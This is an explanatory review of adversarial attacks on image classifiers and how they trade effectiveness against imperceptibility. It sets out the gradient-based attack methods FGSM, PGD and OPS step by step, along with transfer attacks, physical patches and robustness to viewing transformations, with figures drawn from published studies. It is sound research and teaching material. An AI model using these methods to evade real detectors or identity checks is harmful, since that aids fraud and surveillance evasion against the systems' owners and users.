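# Imperceptibility and Effectiveness in Adversarial Attacks on AI Systems

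## What an adversarial perturbation is and who might notice it

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, intended to make an AI model fail on it. The input can be a photograph, a recording, an email or a road sign in front of a camera. The failure can be a wrong label, a missed object or an answer that takes far too long. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example.

The best-known adversarial examples are altered photographs that a person cannot tell from the originals but that a model labels as something else. Because of them, much of the literature treats invisibility as part of what an adversarial example is. A visible change often works better, though, because the attacker can alter the input more. How much visibility hurts the attack depends on who might see the change and what they would do about it. An alteration is imperceptible if a person cannot tell the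 altered input from the original, inconspicuous if a person can see it but has no reason to suspect anything (like scuffs on an old road sign), and conspicuous if a person can see that something is wrong (like a bag over the sign).

Some people make such alterations to protect themselves. An artist may alter a picture before publishing it so that an image generator learns little from it. This is a defensive perturbation, and the mathematics is much the same as for an attack.

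### The standard problem

Most experiments use a numerical limit on the perturbation in place of a human observer. A colour image is a list of values, three for every pixel (red, green and blue), usually scaled to between 0 and 1. Image files commonly store each value in 8 bits, which gives 256 levels and a smallest step of 1/255. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change an experiment allows. With ε = 8/255, the attacker may move every value up or down by up to eight steps. The ℓ∞ norm, or max norm, of a list is its largest absolute value, so if δ is the list of changes, the rule is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. Two other norms are the ℓ2 norm of δ, which is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and the ℓ0 norm, which counts how many values changed.

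Let x be the original input, y its correct label and L the loss, the number that training pushes down and that is high when the model gets the answer wrong. The attacker's problem is then to

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sets out this problem for norms in general and identifies well over fifty papers on defences that follow the problem's rules. In nearly all of them, the attacker must use an input drawn at random from the data. The attack success rate is the share of altered inputs on which the model fails as the attacker intended. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong label that the attacker chose.

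Finding the best δ is computationally intractable in general, so attackers look for a good one, mostly by following the gradient, which measures how small changes to the input affect the loss. A failed search is therefore only weak evidence that a model is robust. Gilmer and colleagues point to 18 proposed defences that looked sound until other researchers searched harder.

Computing a gradient directly requires access to the model's internals, which many attackers lack. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), classifies attacks by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to send it inputs and see its outputs. Grey-box attacks cover the range between the two. A black-box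 attacker can query the model repeatedly and use its outputs to work out which changes to the input help; recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also compute the perturbation on a surrogate model, which they can inspect, in the hope that it will also work on the real target. Research cited by NIST finds that how often this succeeds depends on the target's own vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity.

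Attacks also differ in aim. An integrity attack makes a system give a wrong output. An availability attack, or denial of service, keeps people from using the system promptly and reliably. One form, the energy-latency attack, requires only the ability to query the model. The standard problem above is an integrity problem, and stealth makes most sense there because a wrong answer does much of its harm while people still trust it. In an availability attack, users notice that the service has stalled no matter what the input looked like.

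### How the subject became tied to invisible changes

People studied how to fool classifiers well before anyone did it with photographs. NIST traces the work to 1988 and to 2004 papers on spam filters. The link with invisibility came later, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the smallest change, by ℓ2 norm, that would make an image classifier give a wrong label of their choosing. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the changes were too small for the human eye to detect. The same altered image often fooled other networks too, including ones with a different design or training data, which is why surrogate models are useful. The finding was interesting because it showed how little the network's processing resembled human sight, though security was not the motive for the work.

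*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) sets a budget, ε, for how far each input value may move, and explains how such small changes can alter a classifier's answer. An 8-bit image discards every difference smaller than 1/255, so a sensible classifier should not change its answer when each value moves by less than that. Yet even a linear scorer, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, can do so. If it has n inputs and the average size of a weight is m, moving every input by ε in the worst direction shifts the score by ε × m × n. With the same budget, the shift therefore grows with the number of inputs.

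A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, for example, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Suppose a linear scorer has a mean absolute weight of 0.001, classifies an image as a cat when the score is above zero, and gives one photograph a score of 3. If the attacker lowers each value with a positive weight by ε and raises each value with a negative weight by ε, the score falls by ε × 150.5. This calculation ignores that values already at 0 or 1 can move only one way.

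| Budget ε | Fall in the score | Score after the change | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 1.18 | 1.82 | cat |
| 5/255 | 2.95 | 0.05 | cat, barely |
| 8/255 | 4.72 | −1.72 | not a cat |

The label flips just above 5/255. At 8/255, a typical single change moves the score by only about 0.00003, but all 150,528 changes move it in the same direction. Random noise of the same size does almost nothing because its changes mostly cancel. If every weight had a size of exactly 0.001 and the direction of each change were random, the score would typically move by about 0.012, roughly 1/390 of the worst case. Training on noise is a poor defence for the same reason. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images with random changes of ±ε, and it still failed on 86.2% of the deliberately altered images.

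To carry the idea over to neural networks they proposed the fast gradient sign method. For each input value it asks whether raising that value would raise the loss, and then moves the value by the full ε in whichever direction does:

δ = ε × sign(∇ₓ L(x, y)).

One pass through the network is enough to compute the gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, gave to a photograph. They used ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step of an 8-bit image on the network's input scale. Their error rates, however, come from much larger budgets. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they used ε = 0.25, a quarter of the full range from black to white. A simple classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong, and a neural network got 89.4% wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues justified this budget by noting that people can still read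 the digits easily, which is a much weaker claim than saying nobody would see the change.

Practitioners knew early on that effectiveness and imperceptibility were in tension. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a software package for building these attacks, describes how a larger value of the setting ε makes misclassification more likely but also makes the change easier for a person to detect.

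The worked example illustrates a principle, but deep networks are not linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linear explanation directly. The networks they studied are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the space of possible inputs into many regions and behave linearly inside each one. If the explanation held literally, an image and its fast-gradient-sign version would be in the same region. They computed every boundary on the straight line between the two and found many. In one set of tests on ordinarily trained networks, lines towards the adversarial image crossed a median of 1.36 times as many boundaries as random lines of the same length. Along the line to the adversarial image, the gradient differed from the gradient at the starting image by more than 250% on average. These networks were for digits and thumbnail photographs,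 but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that images are vulnerable because the network is nearly linear around them.

If the theory is wrong, it matters little to an attacker, because the method still works. But the formula no longer holds, and nobody can read the perturbation budget at which a deep network will fail directly from its weights. Finding that budget requires attacking the network and counting how often it fails.

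### What attackers need from the people who might look

In 2018, Gilmer, Goodfellow and colleagues asked which real attackers, if any, would have to keep their changes invisible, and grouped attackers by the constraints they face.

| Constraint | Who picks the starting input | What the altered input must do |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Not the attacker | Look the same as the original to a person |
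| Content-preserving perturbation | Not the attacker | Keep its content, however visible the change |
| Non-suspicious input | The attacker | Pass for a real input with a person |
| Content-constrained input | The attacker | Carry a certain kind of content or payload |
| Unconstrained input | The attacker | Nothing beyond fooling the model |

A pirate might want to stream a pay-per-view boxing match to people who have not paid. Software compares live streams with the copyrighted broadcast and shuts down any that match it. The pirate cannot switch to other footage, and any alteration has to keep the fight watchable, because that is what the audience came to see. But viewers want the pirate to succeed, so they don't object to alterations they can plainly see, such as odd cropping or a large border. Real pirates do crop films or point a camera at a television screen.

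The non-suspicious attacker does have to avoid alerting a person who would object to the attack. In one example, the attacker hides a command in an innocent-sounding voicemail or television advertisement to control a voice assistant that can unlock a house or place an order. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that this scenario requires someone to be in the room and listening, and the assistant not to confirm the command aloud. If the assistant does confirm it aloud, an attacker who does not mind that reply would hardly mind a strange noise either, so the attack is effectively unconstrained. Even when both conditions hold, the attacker is free to compose a recording from scratch, because nobody in the room has an original to compare it with.

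Spam is by far the oldest example of an attack under a content constraint. A spammer can send any message as long as it gets past the filter and delivers the advertisement. Some spammers put the text in an image designed from scratch to defeat automatic detection. There is no original image, so there is no change to measure. An example of an unconstrained attacker is a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition. The thief can hold up any object that works, limited only by practical matters such as what a person can build.

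The remaining case, the indistinguishable perturbation, is the nearest to the standard problem. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product or service that someone would want to attack and where the change would have to be undetectable, but they "were unable to find a compelling example that required indistinguishability".

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" reviews the examples that other papers had used. The most common was a stop sign with a subtle alteration that makes a driverless car misread it. The paper contrasts this with a photograph of a stop sign that had fallen over. Knocking down a sign takes no knowledge of machine learning, and it defeats the sign detector every time, in any light and from any angle. A subtle pattern may fail when the car approaches from the side or when its software differs from the surrogate model the attacker used to design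 the pattern. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a driverless car must cope with missing signs even when there is no attacker.

Putting faint dots on a licence plate to confuse a traffic camera works no better in their account. People can review the photographs, and a driver can contest a wrong ticket, so a misread plate may just lead to the human review that the attacker hoped to avoid. A clear spray that overexposes the photograph would stop both the camera and the reviewer from reading the plate. If someone alters a cheque so that a cash machine reads a larger sum, a bank teller who later looks at the image will see the true amount. In both cases, an alteration too faint to see leaves the plate or cheque readable to the person who checks it afterwards.

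ε is also an imperfect measure of what people see. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel looks like a tiny change to a viewer, but for most pictures it is a huge change by any of the usual norms. Of two images at the same ℓ2 distance from an original, one can look nearly identical to it and the other badly damaged. Whether a person notices a change also depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to search for one. A small enough ε does guarantee invisibility, but many changes that people would miss are far larger than ε allows.

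Gilmer and colleagues tested what was then the best defence on MNIST, which had withstood many attempts to break it with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. When they changed the background by any amount, leaving the digit and its immediate surroundings alone, the defended model failed on every image. They also drew a line across the digit at a random angle, with no access to the model's internals, and needed a median of six tries to find an error. Any person could see these changes and still read the digit. An even simpler approach, which they call the test set attack, is to submit unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Some defences against small perturbations raise the error rate on unaltered inputs, which makes this attack easier.

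Later reports from working systems support the same conclusion. In a study described by NIST, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking and blurring instead of using optimised perturbations. ID.me, which checks identities for US state agencies, counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, by people who wore masks or used deepfakes or pictures of someone else. The phishing study would have missed any perturbation that fooled the detector completely, because that sample would not have been marked as uncertain. Still, the study suggests that attackers with money at stake often find crude methods good enough.

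### Why anyone would still keep the change small

An attacker can gain from subtlety without depending on it, as Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge. A less noticeable alteration is easier to deny and may work for longer before someone detects it. Somebody will report a fallen stop sign and a road crew will put it back up, while a sign with a few odd marks could stand for months. This matters a lot to an attacker who needs the same trick to work every day, but very little to one who needs it to work once and will be gone by the time anyone looks. Gilmer and colleagues argue that an attacker who cannot make an invisible change can choose a visible one instead, so a defence that stops only invisible changes does not stop the attacker.

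Goodfellow also disagreed with part of the paper's argument. He wrote that counting ordinary errors is the wrong test for security, because an attacker cares whether an error is easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. The fast gradient sign method produces such errors on demand, whereas a naturally confusing photograph may fool only one model once. This is a fair objection to the test set attack, but it does not show that repeatable errors have to be invisible.

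Many researchers study unnoticeable changes for reasons that have little to do with attackers. Such a change should never alter the right answer, so a researcher already knows the correct label for the new image and can test a model on it without asking anybody to label it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant the small-budget problem as a toy problem, and hoped that whatever solved it would also solve harder ones. By 2018 this had not worked well, because the best solutions trained models directly against the chosen norm and seemed not to carry over to other kinds of change. *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a forum summary of Gilmer's paper, suggests that researchers may like the problem because it fits in one short equation and requires no knowledge of any particular application.

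The more persuasive case treats small perturbations as evidence about models. *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (catherio, 2019) calls them a proof of concept. If a system is safe only so long as its classifier never makes an obvious mistake, the ease of finding these examples shows that the system is unsafe, whether or not anyone will attack it this way. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who broke many of the early defences, argues similarly in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He says that a well-known demonstration, in which a perturbed image of a cat is classified as guacamole, points to something fundamental about how all such models behave, even though nobody is going to carry out that particular attack. This argument doesn't depend on attackers having to stay hidden, and it gives no reason to think that real attackers will keep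 to the perturbation budgets that researchers use.

### Who moves first

The outcome also depends on whether the attacker settles on a method before or after the model exists, a distinction Gilmer and colleagues draw. If the attacker goes first, any method that takes no account of the particular model will produce inputs with some statistical pattern in common, and the model's owner can collect samples and train a new model to handle them. If the model comes first, the attacker can study it and compute changes against it, so the owner has no fixed pattern to learn in advance. Most papers on defences assume this second order, which is much harder on the owner, but not all of them make the order clear. Several detectors for adversarial examples seemed to work well until Carlini and David Wagner built new examples designed to evade those detectors.

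Goodfellow and colleagues had already measured something close to this. They trained a successor to the network that failed on 89.4% of altered digits, using adversarial examples as well as clean ones. Alterations computed on the old network fooled the new one only 19.6% of the time. Alterations computed on the new network did no better (17.9%), but they came from the same one-step method used in training, and an attacker who moves after the defender can also switch methods.

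Spammers and filter designers take turns, so neither is stuck with an early choice for long. People who alter their own pictures for protection are in a worse position. In Gilmer's scheme, an artist who does this is the attacker, because the artist changes inputs to make a model fail. The artist has to go first and cannot revise copies of the picture once they are in circulation. A company can download those copies a year later, work out how the picture was altered and train a model that copes with the alteration.

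## Image classifiers: how success rises with the pixel budget

In *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often several attacks succeed as ε rises from 2/255 to 32/255. They used a surrogate model, ResNet-50, to compute perturbations for 1,000 photographs from a benchmark that resembles ImageNet. They then tested the altered photographs on seven other classifiers that the attacker could not inspect. Three were convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters as ResNet-50 does. The other four relied wholly or partly on transformers, which compare patches of the image with one another. Any wrong label counted as a success.

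At ε = 16/255, the simplest attack, PGD, succeeded 32.0% of the time, and the strongest, OPS, succeeded 96.1% of the time. Both attacks had the same pixel budget, but OPS's images differed more from the originals as measured by LPIPS, which uses a neural network's features to measure how different two images look. The LPIPS score was 0.293 for OPS and 0.155 for PGD.

### How the two attacks work

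PGD, or projected gradient descent, is the fast gradient sign method repeated in small steps:

1. Start with the original image, so that δ = 0.
2. Apply the fast gradient sign method to the current image, with a small step α in place of ε.
3. Cut back any change larger than ε and any value that has left the range from 0 to 1.
4. Return to step 2 until the rounds run out.

In symbols, with P for the cutting back, each round computes

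δ ← P(δ + α × sign(∇ₓ L(x + δ, y))).

Dai and colleagues ran ten rounds with α = 2/255. Ten steps in the same direction would move a value by 20/255, so cutting back is needed to keep the change within the budget. Repetition helps because, as Sotoudeh and Thakur found, the gradient changes a great deal along the way, so a direction computed only once is soon outdated.

PGD is very good at fooling the surrogate, but much of what it finds is specific to that network. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains that networks with different designs can be about equally accurate and still have very different boundaries between categories. A perturbation that just crosses a boundary in one network may not cross any boundary in another.

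OPS comes from Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space*. They liken the problem to overfitting, where a model trained on too few pictures does badly on new ones. The usual remedy is to train on resized or otherwise altered copies of the pictures as well. For an attacker, the equivalent would be to compute the perturbation on many models, but the attacker has only one. OPS therefore makes variants of it. Resizing an image before the surrogate classifies it amounts to using a slightly different model, one whose first operation is to resize. Each round of OPS goes as follows:

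1. Compute the gradient at the current image, as in PGD.
2. Make several copies of the image and add a different random noise pattern to each.
3. Apply several randomly chosen transformations, or chains of them, to each noisy copy and compute a gradient for every result.
4. Average all these gradients.
5. Add the average to a decaying total from earlier rounds, so that one odd round cannot reverse the direction. This is called momentum.
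6. Move every value by α according to the sign of the total, and cut back to ε.

OPS takes T × (Nₑ × Nₚ + 1) gradient computations, where T is the number of rounds, Nₑ the number of noise patterns and Nₚ the number of transformations. Ten rounds of PGD take 10 gradient computations, while the largest version of OPS that Guo and colleagues timed, with 30 noise patterns and 30 transformations, takes 9,010. An attacker can therefore raise the success rate by using more computation, without increasing ε.

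The theory behind OPS is weaker than its results. Guo and colleagues argue that the target model must be close to the surrogate, but they define the distance between two models as the difference in their average loss. By that definition, two classifiers with the same average loss are at distance zero, however differently they work.

The published success rates also need a correction, because Dai and colleagues include the surrogate in their average along with the seven target models. If PGD fooled the surrogate on every photograph, which is likely at this budget, its average on the seven targets was (8 × 31.98 − 100) / 7, or about 22%. The same correction lowers the OPS average only from 96.1% to 95.5%, so the real gap between them is probably wider than the published one. The experiment covers only transfer between model designs, which *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks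 on vision systems, distinguishes from transfer between tasks and between training datasets.

### Comparing attacks at equal success

Zhao and colleagues had earlier compared 23 transfer attacks, which compute the perturbation on a surrogate model, under the same limit on the largest pixel change. By five measures of image quality, almost every attack left more visible damage than plain PGD. They concluded that stealth may conflict with success on unfamiliar models.

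Dai and colleagues see the same pattern at 16/255, at least by some measures. These are five of the seven attacks they tested:

| Attack | Main addition to PGD | Success | LPIPS | NIQE | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | None | 32.0% | 0.155 | 8.29 | 40.9 |
| MI-FGSM | Momentum | 42.9% | 0.289 | 13.08 | 59.9 |
| DIM | Random resizing and padding | 57.1% | 0.296 | 10.34 | 76.4 |
| MDCSMEF | Gradients averaged over nearby images, shrinking steps | 81.2% | 0.214 | 7.08 | 112.3 |
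| OPS | Random noise and transformations, momentum | 96.1% | 0.293 | 6.75 | 143.2 |

Lower is better in the last three columns, but the metrics rank the attacks differently. NIQE rates the naturalness of an altered image without comparing it to the original, and OPS has the best NIQE score. FID compares the whole set of altered images with the clean set, and it worsens with each increase in attack success. But FID, like LPIPS, uses features from an image classifier, and an attack that transfers well presumably disturbs the features of many classifiers. Some of the rise in FID may therefore reflect how well the attack works rather than how visible the changes are to a person.

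Dai and colleagues call the conflict between success and imperceptibility "an artifact of fixed-budget evaluation". PGD's images look clean at ε = 16/255 partly because the attack is weak. A stronger attack can match its 32% success rate with a much smaller budget, and then it has better image scores. To reach roughly 50% success, MI-FGSM needs ε = 22/255, while MDCSMEF needs only 6/255.

Dai and colleagues are right to compare attacks at equal success rates rather than equal pixel budgets. Someone who needs to fool half the targets would choose MDCSMEF at 6/255. It looks worse than PGD at a budget nobody needs to use, but that is a poor reason to call it less stealthy. In a second experiment, with a transformer as the surrogate, they compared attacks at about 63% success. PS Attack, which was designed to be hard to see, had an LPIPS of 0.320, compared with 0.042 for OPS with a modification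 that Dai and colleagues add.

Although the ranking of attacks was an artifact of using one budget, the trade-off between success and budget holds within each attack. MDCSMEF succeeds 50.1% of the time at 6/255 and 81.2% at 16/255, which is nearly three times the budget. For MI-FGSM, raising ε from 16/255 to 22/255 adds only 7 percentage points. A better attack reaches a given success rate with a smaller budget, but its user still has to accept larger changes to succeed more often.

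Attackers also gain less from each increase in the pixel budget as their success rate rises. MDCSMEF gains about 50 points from its first six steps of budget and 31 from the next ten. OPS already succeeds on 96.1% of images at 16/255, so doubling its budget to 32/255 would allow more visible changes but add at most 4 points.

Transfer attacks, which are made without access to the target, normally need larger perturbations than white-box attacks, as Zhao and colleagues note. Larger perturbations are easier to see in the image. But the attacker sends the target no trial inputs, so its owner has no series of suspicious queries to notice before the attack.

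### Why ε says little about what people see

ε takes no account of how many values reach the limit, or of whether the changes fall in a clear sky, where speckle shows, or in foliage, where it mostly doesn't. Nor does it distinguish scattered dots from a coloured blotch.

The modification that Dai and colleagues propose, called ST, shows how much room this leaves. Attacks that follow the sign of the gradient push many values all the way to the limit, which produces coloured speckle and ringing around edges. ST therefore has the attacker maximise

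L(x + δ, y) − λ‖δ‖∞, still with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where λ sets the price of a large maximum change. The max norm is awkward to handle directly because it depends only on the largest entry. ST uses the fact that λ‖δ‖∞ equals the largest value that the sum of δᵢzᵢ can take over all lists z whose absolute values add up to at most λ. It keeps such a list, v, with one entry for each colour value in the image. In every round the attack takes its usual step minus α × v and cuts the result back to ε. It then updates v from the new changes and shrinks it until its absolute values again add up to no more than λ. The shrinking sets small entries to zero, so v pushes back mainly on the values that have been moving furthest.

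With ST, the success rate of MI-FGSM at ε = 16/255 rose from 42.9% to 44.2%, while its LPIPS fell from 0.289 to 0.198. The largest change was still generally 16/255, but the typical change fell. Its size can be calculated from the published peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which equals −20 log₁₀ r, where r is the root-mean-square change on a scale from 0 to 1. PSNR rose from 26.92 to 29.48, so r fell by about a quarter, from about 11.5/255 to about 8.6/255.

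Averaged over all seven attacks, ST lowered LPIPS by 17%. That figure may be slightly too high, since Dai and colleagues chose λ for each attack by its image scores on the same 1,000 photographs they used to report results. The gains were also smaller with the transformer as surrogate. They acknowledge that the study was further limited by using no human judges and by testing only digital images, not images that had been printed or viewed through a camera.

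### What people saw

In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) asked people whether images altered by "unrestricted" attacks looked modified. These attacks have no pixel budget and instead recolour a picture or partly redraw it with an image generator. Their inventors had claimed that the results look unmodified, but some had offered only automated scores as evidence, and Fazlija and colleagues found no earlier human study with statistically significant results.

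People recruited online had to pass a colour-vision test and identify the edited picture in at least five of six pairs to take part. The 346 who qualified each rated 50 unaltered photographs and 50 altered ones on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Photographs were assigned at random, so a participant would not normally see both versions of the same one. Participants spent about seven seconds on each image.

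Each attack had a separate group of participants, who saw only images that had fooled the classifier.

| Attack | What it does | Success | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | Recolours each region from a range of realistic colours | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | Alters the image's compressed form inside an image generator | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| ACA | Searches among images that a generator could plausibly make | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |
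| cAdv | Recolours regions with a colourisation model | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| SemAdv | Shifts the hue and saturation | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| AdvPP | Samples images that keep the original's meaning and fool the model | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |

Fazlija and colleagues had decided to call an attack imperceptible if the two mean ratings were within 0.2 of each other. None of the six attacks passed, with gaps ranging from 1.1 for AdvPP to 2.7 for NCF. A failed equivalence test can just mean that the sample was too small, but here the opposite test, for a gap larger than 0.2, would have been significant for every attack.

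The test was hard for the attacker because participants were looking for edits and had just read about common kinds. Someone scrolling past the same pictures might suspect nothing. The study therefore refutes the claim that the changes are imperceptible, but it does not settle whether some of them are inconspicuous. AdvPP and ACA did make participants less sure of their judgments. The groups that saw these attacks rated the unaltered photographs lower than the other groups did and took longer over the task.

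In Fazlija and colleagues' averages for six attacks, those that fooled the classifier more often also tended to produce images that looked more modified, with a rank correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean identical rankings). This conflicts with their conclusion that success against the classifier does not correlate with imperceptibility. Six attacks are a small sample, and they differ in much besides strength, but NCF fooled the classifier most often and people least, while AdvPP did the reverse.

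*SCOOTER* separately compared images made by the same attack. Images that fooled more of four other classifiers looked hardly more modified than the rest, with correlations between realism and the number of classifiers fooled ranging from −0.16 to 0.08. These results provide little evidence about the effect of increasing an attack's strength, because each attack ran at its usual settings.

The automated measures agreed poorly with human judgments. A combined ranking from eight of them put NCF first for image quality, although people found its pictures the most obviously altered. Fazlija and colleagues also compared 15 measures, including LPIPS, with the human ratings image by image. TOPIQ, the most consistent, had a correlation of 0.46 for SemAdv but below 0.3 for the other five attacks.

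This weakens any conclusion that Dai and colleagues draw from image scores alone, since their scores include TOPIQ and LPIPS. It doesn't overturn their main comparison, because recoloured photographs are a different test from faint noise, and a measure may work better on one than the other. The pixel budgets at 50% success also support the comparison without any perceptual measure, since one attack stayed within 6/255 while the other needed 22/255.

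AI models can also detect some altered images. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, rated 96% of the unaltered photographs as real and 95% of NCF's pictures as modified, but it caught only 29% of AdvPP's. Checking a full set of images this way cost about $5, compared with about £215 for a human study. Zhao and colleagues found that different transfer attacks produce images that are easy to tell apart by their visual features alone. A classifier's owner who collects altered images might therefore work out which method produced them, even if no person could see anything wrong.

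### What a defence changes

The most common defence, adversarial training, builds the attacker's problem into the training of the model. It looks for weights θ that keep the loss small even for the worst change within a budget:

minimise over θ the average of max L(x + δ, y; θ), where ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Adversarial training alternates between attacking the current model and adjusting its weights to make the attack less effective. If this succeeds, an attacker using the same kind of change needs a larger budget to reach the same success rate.

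Fazlija and colleagues targeted a defended model of this kind, the ResNet-50 that RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, listed as most robust to changes of up to 4/255. They chose it to make attackers go beyond the usual pixel limits, and some of the results fit that expectation. NCF and cAdv produced more garish pictures than the samples in the papers that introduced those attacks. Fazlija and colleagues point out that the defended model may have forced stronger changes, or that the attacks' inventors may have picked their best-looking samples.

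A seventh attack, GA-DMI-FSA, uses a group of surrogates and stops at the smallest change that fools a second group. It fooled the defended model on only 108 of 2,966 photographs, a success rate of 3.6%. Even these 108 got a mean rating of −0.52, against 0.49 for unaltered photographs. The attacks that people found hardest to spot thus almost never worked on this model. Nobody rated images made by the same attacks against an undefended ResNet-50, so it is unclear how much of the visible damage the defence caused.

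The defence reduces an attacker's success much less when the changes can be visible. NCF, which alters colours noticeably, still succeeded on 92.2% of the photographs. An ordinary ResNet-50 labelled 66% of NCF's pictures correctly, so the colours had fooled this particular model without making the objects unrecognisable to classifiers in general. Adversarial training had protected the model against small changes but not against this kind of attack, much as Gilmer and colleagues warned.

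Attackers can also beat a defence without exceeding the pixel budget it is meant to cover. The defence DiffPure uses an image generator to clean each picture before classification. Its inventors reported better results than adversarial training, even against white-box attacks. Zhao and colleagues got past it with transfer attacks, which require less knowledge of the target, while staying within the pixel limits its inventors said it covered. The successful perturbations altered the picture's content rather than resembling random noise. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a defence can overfit to the kind of attack its designers had in mind. In that case, the attacker needs a different kind of perturbation, which may be no more visible.

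### Data that nobody views as a picture

A pixel budget has no direct equivalent in a table of loan applications. The columns may hold income, number of children and occupation, so no single ε suits them all, and an occupation can't change by a small amount. The bank also has no original row to compare with the altered one. "Imperceptible" therefore has to mean that the row could pass for a genuine application: each value is allowed, the columns agree with one another (a 22-year-old cannot have worked for 30 years), and the combination is not rare enough to stand out. Each of these rules limits the attacker's options, so making them stricter can lower the best possible success rate but never raise it.

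A similar conflict arises with 3D point clouds, the sets of points that a laser scanner uses to record a shape. Guo and colleagues describe several attacks that penalise unnatural shapes so that people will not notice the change. According to the paper on AdvPC, a later attack, perturbations made this way tend to fit the surrogate model too closely and transfer poorly to other models. Altered point clouds also tend to contain stray points away from the surface, and two simple defences delete points before the shape reaches the model.

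## Printed patches and altered road signs

In the attacks described so far, the attacker could give the classifier an exact image file. When the classifier gets its images from a camera, the attacker can only alter something in front of the camera. The printer, distance, angle and light all change the pixel values before they reach the classifier, and this tends to erase faint alterations.

The linear scorer from the worked example shows one reason. A budget of 8/255 lowered the cat's score by 4.72 because every pixel was changed in the direction that lowered the score, given that pixel's weight. If the camera turns slightly and the picture shifts one pixel to the left, each change is multiplied by the neighbouring pixel's weight instead. If neighbouring weights are unrelated, the effects of the changes mostly cancel, as they did with random noise.

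Distance further degrades the printed pattern, because several printed dots fall on a single camera pixel and average out. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, add that a sensor may not register a very small change and that printers reproduce colours imperfectly. They conclude that there are physical limits on how imperceptible a change can be if it has to work through a camera.

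Faint changes can still work under favourable conditions. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed altered photographs on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone and gave the new photographs to the classifier they had attacked. The largest change was 16/255, and they did not adapt the images for the camera. Of the images that fooled the classifier as files, they measured the share that it labelled correctly after printing and photographing, which they called the "destruction rate". A large fraction of the images still fooled it. But they took the photographs in normal indoor light with the phone roughly facing the page, and software used codes in the corners of each sheet to straighten and crop the pictures. This removed much of the misalignment that a camera on a street would introduce.

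### Optimising over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced the usual remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker looks for an altered image x′ that works on average over many simulated views:

maximise the average over t of [ log P(target | t(x′)) − λ × d(t(x′), t(x)) ].

Here t is a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change of brightness or added noise, and P is the probability that the classifier gives to the attacker's chosen label. The distance d compares the two images in a colour space where colours an equal distance apart look about equally different to people, and λ sets how heavily visible changes are penalised. In each round the attack draws new transformations, computes a gradient through each and averages the results. For a solid object, t includes rendering it from a random viewpoint.

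The linear scorer also shows why this takes larger changes. Suppose the picture may land in any of nine positions, either where it should be or one pixel off in any direction, including diagonally. Each printed spot can then line up with any of nine weights, and the best direction to change it depends on their average. If every weight has a size of 0.001 and a random sign, the weights partly cancel, and their average has a typical size of 0.00027. To bring the cat's score of 3 down to zero, the attacker now needs a budget of about 19/255, compared with slightly more than 5/255 before. The larger change works about equally well in all nine positions.

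Athalye and colleagues found the same pattern in deep networks, where a wider range of views generally requires a larger change. They altered 1,000 photographs and tested each under 1,000 random transformations. The classifier gave the attacker's label 96.4% of the time. For ten virtual objects, they then computed 200 altered surfaces that had to work from many viewpoints. The success rate was 83.4%, and the average distance from the original was about 100 times as large as for the flat photographs. The ratio is only a rough guide because they chose λ differently in the two experiments.

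They also 3D-printed two of the objects, a turtle and a baseball, and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labelled the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and correctly in two. It labelled the baseball as an espresso in 59 and correctly in ten.

### A patch that works in any scene

Attackers can also make large changes to a small part of the scene. In the linear example, a patch covering 5% of the image, about 50 by 50 pixels, contains 7,526 values. Changing them by an average of 0.5, each in the direction that lowers the score, reduces it by 7,526 × 0.5 × 0.001 = 3.76. This is enough to change the label and has the same effect as changing every value in the image by 6.4/255. People can see such a patch, but a camera can also record it easily.

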